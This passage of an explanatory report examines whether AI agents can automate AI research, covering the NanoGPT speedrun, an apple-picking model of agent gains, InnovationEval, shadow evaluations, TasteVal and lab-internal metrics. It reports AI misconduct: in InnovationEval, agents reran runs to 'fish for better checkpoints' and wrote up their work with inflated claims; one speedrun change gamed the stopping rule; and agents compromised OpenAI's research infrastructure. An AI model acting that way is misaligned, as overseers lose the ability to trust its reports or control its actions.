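All the winning changes were to the optimizer and its schedules. Agents improved the preconditioning, which rescales each update according to past gradients, as Muon does. They set upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights from the last part of training, which cancels some of the noise from individual batches. When Fable 5 stopped finding gains from changing one setting at a time, it began testing pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together. One late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

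Prime Intellect found nothing fundamentally new in any run. Nearly all the models found the same ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They reran borderline experiments with several seeds, retested failed ideas after the recipe changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its code.

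The agents could not look anything up, but they had trained on papers and public code. When METR started agents from a speedrun record of November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and named one that a contestant had added after that record. METR discarded those runs and started again from a record of March 2026. None of the models it tested from there showed any knowledge of later records.

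That check does not cover Fable 5 or the optimizer track. Several of the human ideas that lowered the track's record were public by mid-May 2026, and METR gives May 2026 as the training cutoff of Opus 4.8, so the newest models' training data may include some of them. Fable 5's result therefore shows that an agent can assemble and tune a very good recipe from techniques in the literature. It does not show whether agents can invent a method when no better answer is known.

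### The record of October 2026

The largest step in the main contest came from a different kind of change. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg (2026) announced in *N-gram hinted language modeling* a cut in training time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. This made training 6 times faster, a larger gain than the 5.4 times from all earlier records since January 2025 combined.

Earlier entries had left the computer's ordinary processors mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of text. The language model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. A line from *The Merchant of Venice* appears too rarely for a small model to memorise, but the table can supply the next word after a single occurrence. On several passages of this kind, the hints cut the loss from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19,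 raising the probability the model gave each correct token from about 1–3 percent to about 83–97 percent. Most of the total gain came from more ordinary repetition, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

Brunborg calls the time a world record, but it is unclear whether the contest's maintainers have accepted it, or how much help Brunborg had from AI. The contest defines its target as any probability model of language that reaches the loss, which seems to allow a model that consults a table. But contestants have to use the same training data, and the maintainers could object that the table covers far more of it than the model trains on.

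The idea had precursors. Earlier in 2026, a contestant had saved 5 percent with a learned table indexed by pairs of tokens, and the 39.9-second record already used an n-gram table with 84.6 million rows. Brunborg's version is still a much bigger departure than anything the agents did on the optimizer track, although that track's rules would have forbidden it. Its value outside the contest is less certain than Muon's. A frontier model trains on far more text and has far more capacity to memorise it, so a table of repeated phrases would probably help it less.

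### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot is cheaper than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Each apple is an improvement that nobody has made yet, and the number left on the tree is

apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. Both kinds of spending appear in the first exponent because humans and agents both pick the low apples, while only humans pick the high ones.

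Suppose the agent can reach 60 percent of the apples, and for each $1,000 spent it picks half of the reachable ones that remain. Working alone, it leaves 70 percent of all the apples after $1,000, 55 percent after $2,000 and 47.5 percent after $3,000. It picks fewer apples with each further $1,000, so running it twice as long does not double the gain, and at least 40 percent of the apples are always left. People start more slowly but can eventually reach every apple.

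A laboratory should therefore pay for the agent first and switch to people when the next dollar would find as many apples either way:

λ · r_A · e^(−r_A·x_A) = r_H · [λ · e^(−r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)]

The left side is the number of apples found by spending the next dollar on the agent, and the right side is the number found by spending it on people. Earlier human work reduces both sides equally, so it cancels. If λ is 0.6 and the agent finds low apples ten times as fast per dollar as people do, the two sides are equal when e^(−r_A·x_A) is 0.4/5.4, or about 0.07. By then the agent has picked 93 percent of the apples it can reach. Progress then returns to the human pace until a more capable model raises λ and allows another jump.

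### The model against the numbers

METR's own experiment is consistent with this. It gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve the March 2026 record on the main track. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran their scripts. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, mostly early in their runs.

METR expresses such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, assuming people pay $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. It depends heavily on that assumption. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people paid $1,000 for each 1 percent, and $14,400 if they paid $10,000.

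The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 70 percent of them, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data. One rejected change, which would be useless outside the contest, stopped training as soon as the loss first touched the target.

Fable 5's much larger gain is consistent with these results. METR started its agents from a script that people had been improving for almost two years and that other agents had already worked on. Prime Intellect started from a baseline that people had already shown how to improve by 690 steps. In the apple-picking model, an agent's gain depends on how many easy improvements are left, so the gain from Prime Intellect's baseline should be much larger.

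The model also says that an agent slows down sharply and then stops. Fable 5 certainly slowed down. It closed 40.6 percentage points of the gap on the first day and 41.2 points over the next 7.7 days, or about 5 points a day. Whether it was about to stop is harder to tell, because two very different curves pass through both results, with t in days:

levelling off: share closed = 82% × (1 − e^(−0.68t))

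logarithmic: share closed = 40.6% + 19% × ln t

On the first curve, which has the form of the apple-picking model, Fable 5 could never close more than 82 percent of the gap and could gain only about 17 more steps after day five. On the second, logarithmic curve, each doubling of time closes another 13 percentage points of the gap, and the agent would match the human entry after about 23 days. The retest that saved 31 steps would favour the logarithmic curve if it came after day five, but Prime Intellect says only that it came late.

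Other runs also give reasons to doubt that gains stop quickly. Opus 4.8 closed 16 points on its first day and 23 over the next two, so it had barely slowed. In METR's experiment, the newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, even at thousands of dollars. But Sonnet 5 closed 25 points on its first day and only 2 on its second. Perhaps agents do run out of improvements within their reach, but for the best models this takes weeks instead of hours.

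### New ground and new models

The equation assumes that one discovery never makes another possible. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in practice a human discovery can give agents more to do, and Prime Intellect saw this happen in May. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had internet access and could read other contestants' entries. They reached about 3,040 steps before people overtook them with new variants of Muon. The agents then combined and tuned those ideas overnight, reaching 2,930 and 2,950 steps, below the best human result of 2,990. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents "need upstream human records to keep improving".

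GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. It got down to 2,950 steps with access to human ideas, weeks of work and occasional human intervention, and to 3,234 when it worked alone for 1.1 days in August. The comparison is unfair because the first experiment ran much longer, but the gap is consistent with a large contribution from people.

The rapid arrival of new models is the strongest objection to the gloomier reading of the apple-picking model. The first day of each August run allows a fair comparison between generations. Kimi K2.7 closed 7 percent of the gap, and Kimi K3, using the same agent software, closed 22 percent. GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 19 percent, while Opus 4.8 closed 16 percent and Opus 5 closed 36 percent. Each of these differences is larger than the usual difference between two runs of one model. Fable 5, without internet access, also went well below every record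 that existed in May. If a stronger model appears every few months, a laboratory will hardly notice that each one stalls. Cunningham and Shetty themselves expect overall progress to look smooth for this reason.

Agents have also continued to improve the main track. Wang (2026) reported in June that an automated system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. This 3 percent gain is twice what Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's test, and Recursive's system started from a faster script. But Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents given 2.7 days on eight GPUs recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress.

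So far, the fourth premise holds better across generations of models than within one run. But large research teams build the new models, so progress that depends on those models still depends on researchers, unless the agents' own discoveries produce the next model. Cunningham and Shetty work out when those discoveries would be enough to sustain progress without people. Let f be the number of additional apples an agent picks when its reach rises by one unit, and β the amount by which each additional apple raises the next model's reach. Progress sustains itself if f × β is greater than 1. If f × β is 1.2, an initial rise of 1 in reach leads to further rises of 1.2, 1.44 and so on without limit. If it is 0.8, the rises shrink, and their total, including the first, never exceeds 5.

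The speedrun shows how much more each generation of agents can find on one small task, which gives some information about f. Nobody has measured how much a better recipe for a 124-million-parameter model contributes to the next frontier model, so the speedrun gives no information about β.

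## Tests of whether agents can invent a method

The agents in the speedrun lowered a loss that people had chosen, mostly with techniques from the literature. We can learn little about invention from such a test, because a new technique scores no higher than an old one that lowers the loss by the same amount.

Selecting ideas by a fixed score can also reject a good one too early. When the vision transformer was trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, and it overtook them only when trained on far more data. A program that kept whatever did best on ImageNet would have discarded it, so its designers had to judge that it was worth testing with more data.

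A test of invention needs a problem that people have solved but whose solution the agent cannot have read. Two groups found such problems in 2026, one in a paper newer than the models' training data and the other in papers not yet published.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tests whether an agent can match a recent human invention in post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model that has already learned to predict text. The invention is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model attempts a problem and gets feedback, such as an error message. Training then moves the model's ordinary predictions towards those it makes when it can see the feedback, so it learns from its mistakes without a stronger teacher model.

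GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. They had no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run and interpret the experiments, and decide when to stop. Owen and Bye then compared each agent's gain over the baseline with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

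Fable 5 had done far better on the speedrun's optimizer track, where it closed 82 percent of the gap to the best human entry. That run took only about 1,700 GPU-hours, so a lack of computation doesn't obviously explain the difference. The two tests set different targets, and post-training experiments may well take longer than speedrun experiments. Still, the contrast is what one would expect from an agent that is very good at combining known techniques and much worse at finding one it has never read about.

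### Inflated results

Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and let random variation produce a better score.

An honest agent can also keep lucky changes by accident, as autoresearch probably did, but the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, and don't claim to know how far the models' behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

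The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave long explanations of mechanisms that had little effect and barely acknowledged existing work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. Owen and Bye note that nothing in the write-ups was directly untrue, which makes this kind of misreporting hard to catch without repeating the analysis.

Misreporting matters more as real discoveries become rarer. Suppose one project in twenty produces a real improvement, and the agent reports success in that one and in half of the other nineteen. A laboratory would then receive about ten reports of success for every real improvement. To find the real one, people would have to check every report or build a checker that the agents couldn't fool. The second premise, that an automatic score that takes little compute ranks candidates well, fails if the agent can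 repeat the measurement until it gets a favorable result. Prime Intellect required repeated runs to guard against this.

### Agents that knew the answer

While Owen and Bye were finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both showed signs of having memorised its details, so they no longer had to invent anything, but they still did not fully solve the task.

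Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO and building on it. Its write-up mentioned neither SDPO nor any other earlier work, although Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several experiments went badly, and described a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, and Fable 5's result still fell short of SDPO's.

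They conclude that agents have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found something similar earlier: the best agents of 2025 struggled to reimplement known nanoGPT improvements, even with detailed hints. Agents have clearly improved at this since, at least on the nanoGPT task. But people also often find it hard to reproduce a published method, because papers leave out settings that matter, and Fable 5.1's experiments may have failed for the same reason.

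The follow-up also changes how to interpret the first result. If an agent cannot match SDPO even when given the paper, its failure without the paper is weaker evidence that it lacked the idea. It might have thought of an equally good method, implemented it badly and dropped it.

SDPO is a demanding standard because researchers publish the methods that worked, while many other attempts never become papers. If a capable human team with the same budget had a one in ten chance of finding something as good, two such teams would both fail 81 percent of the time (0.9²). InnovationEval compares the agents with the published method, not with people who started from the same baseline and had the same 3,000 GPU-hours. It has also used only one method so far. Agents might do better on a new optimizer, where an experiment can be short, or worse on something that needs a longer chain of steps. Owen and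 Bye plan to repeat the test with more methods, and they expect scores to rise because progress has been exceptionally fast.

### Two unpublished research questions

InnovationEval still gives the agent a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

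The first question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the structure of the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The second, from a group at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a type of network that makes predictions from tables of data. The group asked for a way to detect when new data differs too much from the data the network has learned from.

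The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, a separate budget for GPUs, and full web access. It could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their co-authors beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would.

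The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Language-model budget spent | just over a third | about 40% |
| References, agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References, original paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents had more trouble judging what the evidence showed than coming up with ideas. Both reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, and the personas paper got its highest mark for originality. The personas agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, dropping the other two methods once the first gave some encouraging results. Much later, a comparison with a rival method overturned the agent's main claim.

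The TabPFN agent tested a handful of signals from inside the network (six, by its own reviewer's count), found that none detected the change in the data, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. If one possible signal in ten worked, six chosen at random would all fail 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶), so the six failures are weak evidence that no signal would help. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

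In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the agents' reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, including that the examples were hand-picked. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them alike, narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of three outside reviewing programs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this program cannot be trusted on its own.

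An AI reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad would be very valuable, because developers could use its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show whether their reviewer could do this. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

They found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, a surprising contrast with InnovationEval. The agents began with attractive claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. The difference may lie in the task, because an agent with a fixed score to beat can gain by rerunning an experiment, while an agent writing a paper can finish the job by reporting a negative result. InnovationEval also used different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that the fixed score caused the misreporting.

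### How far the rejections can be trusted

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have marked down papers that took a different approach. Two of the project's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, already had a well-known position in the debate on self-improving AI, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They recruited collaborators who did not all share that position and released the expert reviews and the agents' logs.

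Bias probably did not decide the outcome. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which is grounds for rejection without review, and the agents' own reviewer agreed with much of the criticism. People also helped the agents by extending the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and asking for a more readable final draft.

The small sample is a better reason for caution. The study covered two questions and used one main model, Opus 4.8, which was soon surpassed. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. This makes a fault in OpenClaw less likely to explain the failures, but it does not show how later models would do. The researchers plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers.

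### Papers that passed peer review

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that generates a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. It can start from code templates that people supply or search without them. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

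Workshops have lower standards than the conferences that host them, and this one accepted 70 percent of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the system's developers submitted three papers, one scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed in advance. At the workshop's normal rate, three average submissions would have had a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), and about two would have been accepted. The result shows that a program could produce a complete and passable paper as early as 2025, which was new, but it is not evidence of a notable discovery.

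A paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard in the same year when it was accepted into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People prepared the manuscript and helped answer the reviewers.

Acceptance is a noisy measure even at the best conferences. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers independently, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Since a program can write papers cheaply, a developer could submit many and announce only the accepted ones. Shadow evaluations avoid this problem, but they take days of an expert's time for each paper.

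PreTrainBench returns to a fixed score and gives agents 16 H100 GPUs for 24 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. Its results have led to a dispute about reused recipes. As in the speedrun, a good score reached with published techniques is useful but is not evidence of invention.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents' judgment is improving. Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and TasteVal tests the last two. For each of eight unpublished research problems, the model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Every model is paired with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill have little effect on the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

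Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. The result is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute the expert needed for a given score / compute the model needed for the same score

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the expert's experimental compute. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight or very large. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

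The final scores show no such acceleration, with the models' performance still doubling only about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true because research gains flatten out. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.50 after 17 hours of compute and only 0.52 after 40. A model that reaches 0.52 in 17 hours has a multiplier of 2.3, although its score is only 0.02 higher than the expert's was at 17 hours. Primer's compute savings over the ordinary transformer grew in the same way when the transformer had almost stopped improving. The multiplier is the right figure for a laboratory short of GPUs, while the final score is more relevant to whether agents find things that people would not.

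TasteVal weakens one explanation for the shadow evaluation results, that language models in general are bad at designing experiments. Opus 5.5, two releases newer than Opus 4.8, did better than good human researchers at a large part of what Opus 4.8 got wrong. But in TasteVal, somebody has already chosen the problem and how to score it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and their standard was too low.

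### METR's measurements of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the organisation's best-known chart and warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The chart shows each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is the time a person needs to complete the task. In the original chart, the best models' horizon doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year.

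The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is similar to what the shadow evaluations required, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring before there is a score to improve.

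Such abilities are hard to measure partly because the human times become less certain as tasks get longer. Few people attempt a task that takes weeks, some of them fail, and for some tasks METR has to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if the people who tried the hardest tasks were the most skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

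A long time horizon on METR's tasks also may not carry over to ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, the horizon extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal records for the same model.

Progress can speed up even if agents invent nothing. In a separate investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work, though Anthropic had some key evidence removed from the public version.

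Kapoor and Narayanan explain the limit on such gains with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If half the work is done a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Agents that took over only the engineering could therefore about double a laboratory's pace if engineering had filled half its time. Making the agents even faster would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining time would be spent on the work people still do.

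## What human researchers contributed in these cases

How much agents can speed up AI research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. In each search since 2016, somebody had to define which designs the program could propose, choose how to score them, supply any starting design, check the result and decide whether to use it. The table shows who did each job.

| Case | Possible designs | Score | Starting design | Check of the result | Decision to use it |
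|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Google search, 2016 | people | people | none | people | people |
| NASNet and AmoebaNet, 2017–18 | people | people | people's plan for stacking cells | people | people |
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | people | people | empty program | people | no known use |
| Primer, 2021 | people | people | transformer | people | people |
| Lion, 2023 | people | people | AdamW | people | people |
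| ASI-Arch, 2025 | agent, within linear attention | people, plus a language model's rating | DeltaNet | program, then people | no known use |
| AgentNAS, 2026 | agent | people | agent | program, then people | no known use |
| autoresearch, 2026 | agent, within one file | people | a person's script | program, then people | people |
| Fable 5 on the speedrun, 2026 | agent, within the rules | people | people's script | program, then people | no known use |
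| Shadow evaluations, 2026 | agent | agent | none | agent, then people | people rejected the papers |

Defining the search space is the job that has shifted most from people to programs. Up to Lion, people listed every operation a program could use, while most agents of 2025 and 2026 could write any code the rules did not forbid. Agents also took over jobs the table leaves out, such as reading the literature, writing training code and repairing crashed runs. Programs have only begun to supply the starting design. AgentNAS proposed its own first networks, but most agents began with something people had already refined.

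People still choose nearly all the scores. The exceptions are ASI-Arch, where part of the score came from a language model, and the shadow evaluations, where the agents set their own standard. Choosing the score may be the hardest job to hand over to a program, because a score reflects what people want from the research, which a program cannot find out by running experiments.

Programs now do part of the checking, such as repeating a training run to test a claimed record in Prime Intellect's contest. But people caught the Evolved Transformer's weakness in another codebase and the lucky reruns in InnovationEval. People also made every decision to use a result, although this is weak evidence about what agents could do, because nobody let them make those decisions.

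The table counts jobs rather than the hours spent on them. A person can define the score for an overnight autoresearch run in a few lines of code, so a job that people still do may take little of their time. Figures from inside AI companies give a better idea of how the hours divide.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. By October the figure was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over the same two months, the median researcher's use of agents rose from about $600 to $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI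 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

Those figures measure activity. OpenAI followed them in November with estimates of the agents' success rate, published in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

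EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that the hours are estimates of human effort, not measured times. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and the November estimates probably rest on a similar method. Excluding tasks with unclear outcomes could distort the success rate considerably. If 30 of 100 tasks had unclear outcomes, a success rate of 46 percent among the other 70 would mean 32 known successes, and the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32 to 62 percent.

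The average success rate also depends on which tasks people give the agents. At OpenAI, the share of tasks that involved monitoring training runs grew noticeably between January and August. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of these tasks, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task, raising monitoring from 10 to 40 percent of the total would lift the average from 30 to 47 percent with no improvement in the agents. Better models probably still explain much of the rise, because newer models also did much better on the speedrun, where the task stayed the same.

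Whether a 46 percent success rate saves much time depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a researcher hands over a task that would take *h* hours, spends *c* hours checking the result, and does the whole task personally if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, handing the task over saves time on average when

c + (1 − p)h < h, which simplifies to c < ph

To save time on a three-hour task, checking has to take less than 83 minutes at October's success rate and less than 41 minutes at March's. If it takes 30 minutes, the researcher saves an average of 53 minutes in October but only 11 in March, so doubling the success rate multiplies the time saved by almost five. This assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the check always catches it. In practice, researchers often rescue an attempt partway through. In the six months to July, more than half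 of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An error that the check misses, however, can waste far more time than the task would have taken.

The success rates also leave out whether a task was worth doing, and they cannot cover work that nobody delegates.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is an attempt to list all the work involved in AI R&D, including the parts that benchmarks miss. It is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Epoch AI divided research at a frontier company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a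 general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

OpenAI has since used the six categories to sort its agents' work. The table lists OpenAI's findings beside those from the tests in earlier sections.

| Category | Work | Agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue | high-level planning was a minimal share of their output at OpenAI |
| Design | research ideas and specifications | helped with key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra |
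| Build | code and datasets | 25% success on model-serving code |
| Run | training runs, hardware, serving | 79% success on monitoring training runs |
| Analyse | experiments and models | beat experts in TasteVal, did badly in the shadow evaluations |
| Communicate | findings and decisions | exaggerated their results in InnovationEval |

When Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers in 2024, they mostly expected engineering work such as coding and debugging to drive automation at first. Anthropic makes a similar division in *When AI builds itself*, defining engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. The researchers were roughly right, since agents do a lot of engineering and very little planning. But the widest gap in OpenAI's figures is between monitoring runs and writing serving code, which are both engineering tasks, so a task's place in the research process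 is a poor guide to how well an agent will do it.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and its list of tasks a first attempt. It warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. Some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues, might disappear.

Anthropic applied the same scale to its own staff's work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Work counts as led by Claude when it reaches level 4. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives more details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from internal work records,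 messages and documents. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

A model may overrate its own contribution. The estimate also likely misses work that leaves no written record, such as a conversation about which project to drop, which is the kind of work people still do. The true share that Claude leads may therefore be lower than 26 percent.

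Even at face value, that share would explain only part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If the work Claude leads took no human time, the other 74 percent would still limit the overall speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's pace on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If both estimates are right, much of the gain comes from work that people and Claude do together. Lorica adds that the 1.9 falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. That lower figure would leave much less to explain beyond the work Claude leads.

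People also still supervise because the output often isn't good enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Researchers as directors

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working "under human supervision" by March 2028. For now, it says, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, which is a reason to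 keep people in charge even if agents become better researchers.

This view implies that a laboratory needs fewer researchers to make the same progress, with each directing more agents. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers already average a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. But the target for 2028 does not settle how many supervisors a laboratory would need, or whether they would still have to be researchers.

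OpenAI's staff have begun to doubt that agents will keep relying on people for ideas. In interviews for the November report, they said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgment.

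Some forecasts put full automation earlier than OpenAI's target. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Those figures cover a short period, and the forecast extends them a long way. The tasks that agents took over in the first half of 2026 were presumably the easier ones, and deciding what to work on may not be automated at the same rate.

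### Researchers as partners

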